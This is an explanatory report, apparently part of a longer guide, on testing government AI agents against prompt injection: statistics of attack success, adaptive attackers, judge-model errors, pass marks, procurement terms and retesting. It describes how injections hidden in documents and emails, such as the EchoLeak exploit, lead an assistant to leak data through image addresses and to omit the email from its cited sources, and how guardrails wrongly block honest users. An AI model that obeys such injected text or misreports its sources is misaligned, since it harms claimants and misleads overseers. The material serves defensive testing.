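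Detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 independent prompts. Official guidance can get this number wrong. A footnote in IMDA's Starter Kit gives it as roughly 10,000, but that many independent prompts would reveal the fault only 63% of the time.

A test in which some attacks succeed also needs a range. If the attack using the adviser's payslip succeeds against Agent C in 6 of 40 runs, the measured rate is 15%, but the true rate for that payslip could plausibly be between 7% and 29%. If a fix brings the count down to 3 of 40, the drop could easily be due to chance.

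### Attackers who keep trying

An attack that rarely works can still be dangerous if an attacker can repeat it. If an attack works 0.5% of the time, an attacker who makes 200 independent tries has about a 63% chance of at least one success, by the earlier formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports success rates both for a single try and for several, and an agency's test report should do the same.

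The formula assumes that every goal is equally hard. If half of an attacker's goals are impossible and attempts at the other half succeed 1% of the time, the average success rate is still 0.5%, but after 200 tries at each goal the attacker has achieved about 43% of them, not 63%. Despite this lower overall rate, the attacker has an 87% chance of achieving each of the vulnerable goals. The same effect probably explains why CAISI measured a rate of 80% after 25 tries when the formula predicts almost 100%.

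Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a way to estimate the risk from many tries without making them all. Testers try each goal, say, 100 times and fit a curve to the way success rates vary between goals. The share of goals still unbroken after *N* tries is then roughly

share unbroken after n tries × (n/N)^α

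where α comes from the curve and is small when many goals are very hard. If half the goals survive 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 20% will survive 1,000. In tests with jailbreaks, predictions for 1,000 tries were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change. One method was less successful than another on a single try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

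Repeating the same attack adds less evidence than trying a new one. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a small open model that obeyed injected instructions about half the time. At least one of ten tries succeeded 99.8% of the time, or 99.5% with a warning in the prompt, but only 93.6% of the time if the attacker kept resending one prompt, because some prompts kept failing. If an agency's 3,000 attempts without a successful attack are 30 payslips run 100 times each, the upper limit on the attack success rate for a new payslip could be as high as 10%, not 0.1%.

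### Attackers who learn

The biggest weakness in these calculations is that they treat an attacker's next attempt as a random draw from the same set. An attacker who has failed 500 times may have learned how the guardrail works, whereas a side effect doesn't become more common because the last 500 patients were fine.

*LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public prompt injection challenge, measured how many attempts attackers can need. Teams that succeeded had an average of 89 failed submissions beforehand against a text classifier and 506 against a judge model, though the numbers varied enormously between teams. GOV.UK Chat blocked about as many attempts in total during pilots with more than 10,000 users, but one determined team might make that many on its own.

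Kurakin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which adaptive attackers raised success rates against twelve popular defences from nearly 0% to over 90%. If an agency had tested one of those defences with fixed attacks and all of them had failed, it would have calculated a very low upper limit on the success rate. That limit would have been correct for the attacks tested but almost no help in predicting the success of later ones. The report should therefore state which kind of attacker the limit applies to, for example "under 0.1% for prewritten attacks in English".

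### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge model can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly marks as failures. If testers know both, they can estimate the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 3% of attacks as successful, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The estimated true success rate is 0.01 ÷ 0.78, or about 1.3%. In 1,000 attempts, about 13 would be real successes. The judge would correctly flag about 10 of those and wrongly flag about 20 of the 987 failures, for a total of 30.

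Testers have to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from runs that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for a range that accounts for this uncertainty. If people had labelled 50 successful attacks and 200 failed ones, the range around the 1.3% would run from zero to about 4%. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, which means the judge is little better than chance.

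At such low rates, it is usually better for a person to read all 30 flagged runs, which takes an afternoon, and a sample of the rest. The agency can avoid the problem entirely for goals that a program can check, such as changing an account number.

The formula doesn't correct for failures that go unreported. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a food and drink ordering assistant whose automatic release check reported no failures in 100 conversations. People who read the same conversations found 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge model had written notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the release check ignored them because it failed a conversation only if the assistant stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. Before an agency relies on a count of zero, its testers should run a few known leaks through the whole reporting process and check that they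 appear in the final count.

### The cost of refusing honest people

Since a system can pass by refusing, the agency needs a second measure: how often it turns away legitimate users.

Because attacks are rare, even an accurate guardrail blocks mostly honest people. Suppose claimants upload 50,000 documents to Agent C in a year, and 50 of them contain hidden instructions. A guardrail that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of genuine documents will stop 45 attacks and about 500 documents from honest claimants, so more than 90% of the documents it blocks will be genuine.

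Whether 500 wrongly blocked documents are acceptable depends on what happens to them. If a caseworker checks each one the next day, the delays do little harm. If the claimant gets an error message and misses a deadline, the guardrail may do more harm than the attacks. The agency should set a maximum rate for wrongly blocked documents before testing, just as it does for successful attacks. To show that the guardrail meets a limit of 0.5%, testers would need to run about 600 varied, genuine documents through it with none wrongly blocked. They should also check whose documents are blocked, since a guardrail that reacts to unusual phrasing might mostly stop people who write in a second language.

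### Setting pass marks

No official rule sets a pass mark for the benefits agency's tests, so the agency has to set its own. IMDA and the Irish guidelines both recommend doing this before testing. The agency can change a mark later if it records its evidence. It might tighten the mark if the remaining failures are serious, or relax it if another safeguard makes them harmless.

IMDA gives the example of Litmus, GovTech's testing service, which by default requires 95% of responses to be safe. Litmus has 1,600 prompts, so an application could give 80 unsafe responses to the full set and still pass. GovTech reasons that most users are harmless and no application can resist every creative attack. This threshold is sensible for a chatbot that might say something embarrassing. But a single failure of the most serious kind, such as output that could mislead citizens, requires investigation whatever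 the overall score. IMDA calls such limits "hard-gates".

A single overall score can hide a serious failure. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a readiness index that scores four things out of 100: the agent's behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and tools, its compliance with rules, and the organisation's control over it. The index multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, so a low score lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary average. Some findings, such as a critical safety failure or misuse of a tool, cap the total below the level needed for release. Missing evidence also blocks release.

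Bousetouane, who works for the company behind the index, tested it on 12 agent configurations in healthcare and finance. The three rated "ready" all passed a separate set of adversarial tests, and the six rated "blocked" all failed. But two of the three rated "ready with caveats" also failed. One of them scored 80 overall despite scoring only 52 for behaviour, because it scored more than 90 for everything else.

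The experiment is too small to show that the index works elsewhere. It also didn't really test the cap, because every blocked configuration already had a score below the release level. The case for blocking findings rests mainly on common sense, because good paperwork doesn't make up for a redirected payment. An agency can adopt the blocking rules and require complete evidence without calculating an overall score.

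### Deciding on Agents A, B and C

The pass marks below are suggestions for the fictional agency. They start from how badly each attack would hurt someone.

| | Agent A, public chatbot | Agent B, staff assistant | Agent C, benefits agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most serious goal | Make it give other people false advice | Reveal a claimant's address to the wrong person | Redirect a payment |
| Finding that blocks release | Any personal data or password in an answer | Any search that returns a file the user can't open, or any canary that reaches an outside server | Any unapproved change to a bank account or to another claimant's file |
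| Pass mark for lesser failures | Upper limit of 5% for embarrassing answers | Drafts disclose no more than caseworkers' own letters do | Upper limit of 1% for wrong income figures caused by hidden text |
| What to remove after a failure | The documents involved | Links and images, then case notes | Permission to change records |
| Who signs | Head of public information | Head of case records and the security official | Head of payments and the security official |

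The release decision is easiest for Agent A. A leaked system prompt alone needn't delay release, but a leaked phone number should, because A isn't supposed to have any personal data and the leak means that someone has put the wrong document in its index. Someone should also investigate every piece of false advice, even if A passes overall.

For Agent B, the number of clean attempts matters less than how the permissions are enforced. Four of the twelve cells in B's permission table are marked "deny", and testers ran 50 questions in each. Even if all 200 runs were clean, the leak rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which is too high for the address of someone hiding from a violent partner. But if the database blocks access to the file, an engineer can inspect the rule and show that the model never receives the address. The test then mainly checks that the rule is set up correctly. If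 the only protection is an instruction to B to be discreet, the agency should remove B's access to the case notes.

The pass mark for B's drafts is based on how well people do the same job, which is one of IMDA's suggestions for cases with no obvious absolute standard. Caseworkers also sometimes include too much information in a letter. The agency could have reviewers check a few hundred old caseworker letters alongside B's drafts, without telling them which are which.

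A low percentage is most misleading for Agent C. Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts to redirect a payment and two succeed. The rate is only 0.07%, but two of the testers' payslips worked, and a dishonest adviser who discovered either one could reuse it for many clients. The agency should block the release and remove C's permission to change bank accounts, rather than reword the prompt until those two payslips fail.

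*NetInjectBench* shows why removing the permission is the better choice. Without a defence, agents took unsafe actions in 82.5% of attacks. Safety instructions in the prompt reduced that to 25.6%. The defence with no failures was a policy gate, which checked each action before the agent could carry it out.

C can then propose a new account number, and a caseworker can confirm it by calling the phone number already on file. This confirmation step needs its own test, because a busy caseworker may approve proposals without reading them. Testers could mix a few false proposals for fake claimants into a normal day's work and count how many caseworkers approve. If they approve most of them, the agency has two weak safeguards and should keep C away from bank details altogether.

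The people who sign off on release should be able to refuse. OMB's memorandum might let the benefits manager accept the risk of C, but the manager has a reason to approve it because it would clear a backlog. The signers should be the head of payments, who would have to explain a stolen payment, and the security official, who already decides whether the wider system can run. Both should see the upper limits, the number of different attacks behind them, and a list of the routes nobody tested. Their signatures should cover only the model version and permissions that the testers used.

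### Can testing justify release at all?

Sceptics argue, with good evidence, that a pass shows only that these particular testers failed to break the system. Red teamers working with CAISI broke a model that had resisted most earlier attacks, and Kurakin and colleagues later did the same to newer models with an automated attacker. An agency that had released C after the earlier tests would have relied on a result that was out of date as soon as a better attacker appeared. On this view, testing can prove that a system is unsafe but never that it is safe, and a pass may give officials false confidence.

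Defenders of testing can accept nearly all of these objections and still argue that it is useful. CAISI concludes from Gray Swan's competition that test results can help buyers choose between models, because failure rates differed sharply and capability alone did not explain the differences. Tests also find faults that an agency can fix, such as a service account that can open every file or a chat window that loads outside images, and these fixes still help when an attacker is more skilled than the testers. Refusing to release anything until someone proves it safe also carries risk, since staff without an approved assistant may paste case notes into a public one.

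The sceptics are right about what a clean score means, but their argument counts against some releases much more than others. If an attacker eventually gets past Agent A's guardrails, the agency will have an embarrassing answer to correct, so it can reasonably release A after good test results, knowing that some attacks will work. If B's database enforces its permissions, an attacker who takes full control of the model still can't fetch files the caseworker isn't allowed to read, but might misuse the files the caseworker is allowed to read.

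For C, the agency should assume that an attack will succeed and ask what the attacker could do next. If the attacker could only propose a change that someone will check by phone, testing can show whether that check works, and the agency can start with a small group of claimants. If the attacker could deprive a thousand people of their payments overnight, even 30,000 test attacks without a success wouldn't justify release.

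## Testing bought-in products and retesting after changes

Most agencies buy their assistants instead of building them, and Microsoft is the supplier they name most often. The 2025 federal inventory has 102 entries for Copilot, excluding uses reported on the short commercial form. That is just under 3% of the total. Government Executive found 25 entries for Anthropic's Claude.

A buyer can't examine the vendor's code or the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), but it can attack the product from outside, as a criminal would, and check everything it has set up itself. The vendor will keep changing the product after release, so the buyer also has to decide which changes require new tests.

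### What the buyer can test

Suppose the benefits agency builds Agent B on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot searches an employee's mailbox, stored files and chats, and the organisation's internal sites (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). Microsoft decides how the search works, but the agency decides who can open each folder. If someone shared a folder of case notes with the whole office years ago, any caseworker can open it, even if hardly anyone knows it is there. Copilot could bring it up in answer to an ordinary question.

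| Part of the product | What the agency can test | What it needs from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Model and guardrails | Whether attacks succeed from outside | Version numbers, known weaknesses, the vendor's own test results |
| Search | Which files each role can retrieve | How the search applies permissions |
| Connected tools | What each tool can change, and for whom | A full list of tools, including those switched on by default |
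| Chat window | Whether links or images carry data out | Notice when the window can display something new |
| Storage and logs | Whether canaries turn up in logs the agency can see | Who at the vendor can read the data, and how long it stays |
| Separation from other customers | Very little | An independent assessor's report |

For the last row, a US agency can usually turn to FedRAMP, the federal programme that assesses cloud services so that many agencies can reuse the results. An assessor can examine how Microsoft keeps customers' data separate, which the benefits agency could never do, but the assessor doesn't know about the agency's badly shared folder.

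### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak, their name for a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could exploit it by sending an employee one email, which the employee didn't have to open. When the employee later asked Copilot about a subject the email seemed to cover, Copilot would retrieve the email together with internal documents. Instructions in the email would lead the model to pick out sensitive information and put it in the address of an image. The employee's browser would then try to load the image, which would send the information to the attacker.

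Microsoft had defences against every stage of this attack, and Ravia describes how each one failed. The injection classifier let the email through because the email read like advice to the employee. A filter that removes outside links missed some ways of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service could fetch content from elsewhere. The researchers also got Copilot to leave the email out of the sources it cited, so testers shouldn't rely on an assistant's citations to learn what it has read.

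Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on June 11, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it and customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

A customer could, in principle, have found EchoLeak. Aim Labs found it without knowing the details of Copilot's search engine or which software matched questions to documents, so it had little that a customer would lack.

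An ordinary release test would probably have missed it, though. Testers who emailed a crude injection would have seen the classifier stop it or the filter remove the link, and recorded a pass. To find the flaw, they would have had to get past each defence in turn, which takes a specialist.

A customer could have spotted the conditions that made the flaw possible more easily than the flaw itself. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* that Copilot had all three parts of the lethal trifecta. An agency that sorted its systems by exposure would therefore have known how much depended on Microsoft's filters.

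It is less clear what the agency could have done about it. Ravia believes no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* reports that Microsoft offers a way to stop Copilot from processing external email, which makes Copilot less useful, and a newer feature that keeps it from processing emails with sensitivity labels. These controls may not have been available in time, but blocking external email is a sensible option for an agency whose staff mainly want help with internal documents. It would not suit Agent B, because caseworkers need B to find claimants' letters.

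Customers could not have repaired Copilot themselves, and Microsoft's central fix protected agencies of every size equally quickly. But customers may hear about a flaw only after it has gone. In *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a June notice about another critical flaw, Microsoft said it had already dealt with the problem and was publishing the notice for transparency. An agency that had tested Copilot the month before might have missed the flaw and recorded a pass.

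### Contract terms that make testing possible

An attack on a hosted product is also an attack on the vendor's computers, so testers need the vendor's written permission. They also need a test tenant, a separate customer space with its own accounts and files, where they can plant fake records without touching real ones.

OMB memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), sets rules for buying AI. They apply to contracts from solicitations issued since September 30, 2025, and to older contracts when an agency renews them. Agencies must, to the greatest extent practicable, test the products on offer before choosing one. The contract must let the agency keep evaluating the product regularly, for example every three or six months, and the vendor must provide the necessary access and time. If the vendor runs the tests, its results should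 be detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce.

The General Services Administration (GSA) has written a standard clause for contracts that agencies make through it. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), covered changes to models much more extensively than the final version. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that GSA narrowed the clause in June and issued the final version in the autumn, which took effect on October 19.

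| Term | Memorandum M-25-22 | GSA's first draft |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to attack | Access and time for independent evaluation | Automated tests at any time, with no mention of human attackers |
| Test tenant | Agencies should consider a test environment on their own networks | Vendor must provide tools for testing the live system |
| Notice of changes | Agencies should consider asking for notice of new features | "Reasonable effort" to give 30 days' access to a major new model before the switch, or 15 for a minor one |
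| Shared results | Vendor can't stop an agency from disclosing test results internally | Vendor's confidential documents stay confidential unless the law requires disclosure |
| Use of agency data | No training of public or commercial models on non-public data without consent | The same ban, which also covers the agency's test data |

The 30 days are valuable because the agency has both the old and new models and can run the same attacks on each. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, praises the final clause for keeping notice, access to the new model and testing by the buyer together, and recommends it to private companies. Notice that a model will be withdrawn helps with planning, but testers can't try attacks on the new model without access to it.

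The draft was weaker on guardrails. It gave a vendor seven days to report a change that materially weakened them, starting when the vendor identified the change, so the weaker version could already be in use. The draft also set a 72-hour limit for reporting security incidents, but FedRAMP's procedures took precedence if the two conflicted. An agency should find out which deadline applies before an incident occurs.

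Vought also says that vendors shouldn't have access to the data agencies use in independent evaluations. This is hard with a hosted product because every test prompt passes through the vendor's computers. GSA's solution was to treat the prompts as government data that the vendor may not use to improve its models. The agency could also hold some attacks back for the final round.

Both sets of rules may leave out some assistants. M-25-22 doesn't cover AI embedded in a common commercial product, such as a word processor. An agency decides whether a product is exempt by asking if it is widely available to the public and has substantial uses apart from AI. A spelling checker is exempt by this test, but a word processor that people use mainly for its AI probably isn't. An assistant that searches case notes seems much closer to the second, even if it is built into office software. GSA's June revision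 had a similar exception for embedded AI, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. An agency that is unsure should write the testing terms into its own order.

A small agency has little power to negotiate with Microsoft, so it benefits most from a standard clause. Even GSA had to compromise on its AI clause. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Microsoft, Palantir and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the June version. The final text includes some changes that industry groups had requested.

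### Why a pass expires

A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions, documents and tools that was tested. Changing any of them can allow an attack or data leak that the system blocked during the test.

A new model version is the most obvious reason to retest, since newer models sometimes resist injection less well than the ones they replace. Agencies don't always choose when to change models. Government Executive reports that the Trump administration ordered agencies to end their contracts with Anthropic after the company's dispute with the Pentagon. An agency that had tested an assistant built on Claude would have to move it to another company's model, and its old attack results would be little help in judging the replacement.

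New documents can matter as much as a new model. If the benefits agency adds a shared mailbox to Agent B's index, anyone who knows the address can get text to the model by sending an email. An engineer comparing version numbers would not see this change, because the software is the same.

A new tool gives an attacker another function to misuse. An injection that could previously only make B write an odd summary becomes far more serious once B can send email. The old tests can't reveal this because they never checked whether B had sent anything.

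Staff often edit the system prompt, and an edit that looks harmless can make prompt injection easier. Suppose claimants complain that Agent C rejects too many documents, and a developer tells it to "follow any notes supplied with the evidence". This would help genuine claimants, but the agent would also be more likely to obey a note that a dishonest adviser had hidden in a payslip.

### The federal definition of a significant change

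Memorandum M-25-21 uses the term "significant modification" for a change that should prompt a new look at a system. It defines this as an update to an AI application, or to the conditions or context in which people use it, that "meaningfully alters the AI's impact" and makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. Examples include changes to the application's functionality, underlying structure or performance, and a significant change in its purpose or scope.

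The impact assessment for a high-impact system must set out how the agency will reassess and test the system after such a modification. Agencies must also report their determinations and waivers to OMB within 30 days of the modification, according to the memorandum's table of deadlines. The Federal Reserve has adopted this reporting rule in its plan, according to National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Roll Out AI Strategy Plans* (2025).

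The definition covers large, visible changes well. If C gains the power to change bank accounts, or the agency starts using it for disability claims, any official would recognise a significant modification. The definition also covers changes in how people use a system, even if its code stays the same.

Its weakness is that the agency has to judge whether a change has made the old tests misleading, and for prompt injection the only reliable way to find out is to test again. A vendor might replace C's model with one that reads payslips equally well but follows hidden instructions twice as often. The accuracy figures wouldn't change, so an official could conclude in good faith that nothing significant had happened. The same could happen with the shared mailbox or the edited prompt. M-25-21 requires monitoring designed to detect changes to the system and its data, but it doesn't specify which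 changes call for another attack test. Agent B, which probably isn't high-impact, falls outside these rules.

### Changes and the tests they should trigger

An agency can avoid arguments about whether a change is "significant" by listing in advance the changes that require retesting. The table is a proposal for the three fictional systems. Each test should finish before the change reaches users.

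| Change | Tests to run |
|---|---|
| New model version or guardrail | All saved attacks, several times each; the permission table; a sample of ordinary work; an automated attacker for Agent C |
| Edited system prompt | All saved attacks; a sample of ordinary work; new attacks aimed at the edited instruction |
| New document collection | A check of who can add to it; planted injections and canaries in that collection; a search for personal data; new columns in the permission table |
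| New tool, or wider permissions for an old one | New attack goals for that tool, tried by an automated attacker and by people; a test of any human approval step |
| Change to the chat window | The link and image test |
| New group of users, or a new language | New rows in the permission table; attacks written by speakers of the language |
| New company handling the data | A review of its access and storage; a canary search in any logs the agency can see |
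| No change for six months | An automated attacker that uses a current model |

The last row is there because attackers improve even when the system hasn't changed. The six-month interval is a judgment, and yearly retests would probably be enough for Agent A.

Urgent security fixes need an exception. If Microsoft had had to give every customer 30 days to evaluate the EchoLeak fix, the flaw would have remained for another month. The vendor should install such a fix at once and tell the agency, which can run its saved attacks afterwards. Vought encourages agencies to include in contracts a right to return to an earlier version if a new one performs badly. Agencies should be careful with this right, because the earlier version may contain a security flaw that the vendor has since fixed.

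### The cost for small agencies

The argument for repeating every test after every change is that parts of a system interact. A new model might be safe with the old tools and prompt yet fail when it processes an unusual document, and nobody can predict this from a table. But full retests are expensive. If B's vendor makes ten notable changes a year, and each retest includes two weeks of work by human attackers, the agency would have to pay for 20 weeks of scarce, skilled labour a year to test one assistant. It would more likely stop testing, or refuse updates that it needs.

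Most of the tests in the table cost far less. Testing B's permission table takes 600 runs, and repeating 30 saved attacks five times each adds 150. At a minute each, all 750 runs would take about 12 and a half hours, so the agency could start them in the evening and have someone read the flagged runs the next day. It could then save the human attackers for new tools and one broad test a year. This plan will miss some interactions between parts, which is acceptable for B if the database enforces permissions. Any new power to change records justifies the full retest for C.

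Even the overnight tests may be too much for a very small Copilot customer such as the International Trade Commission. Dozens of small agencies would duplicate work by attacking the same Microsoft guardrails separately. A central team could test each new version once, in a standard configuration, and give every agency the results. M-25-22 already requires GSA to build an online repository where agencies share tools and contract language for buying AI. Test reports would fit there too, if contracts allow agencies to share vendors' results.

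The small agency would still have to check its own folders, because a central team wouldn't know who should be able to read them. It has 40 staff, so the check might take only an afternoon, using a few roles and a dozen canaries. If nobody has time to repeat the check after an update, the agency can disconnect the assistant from its sensitive files until someone can.
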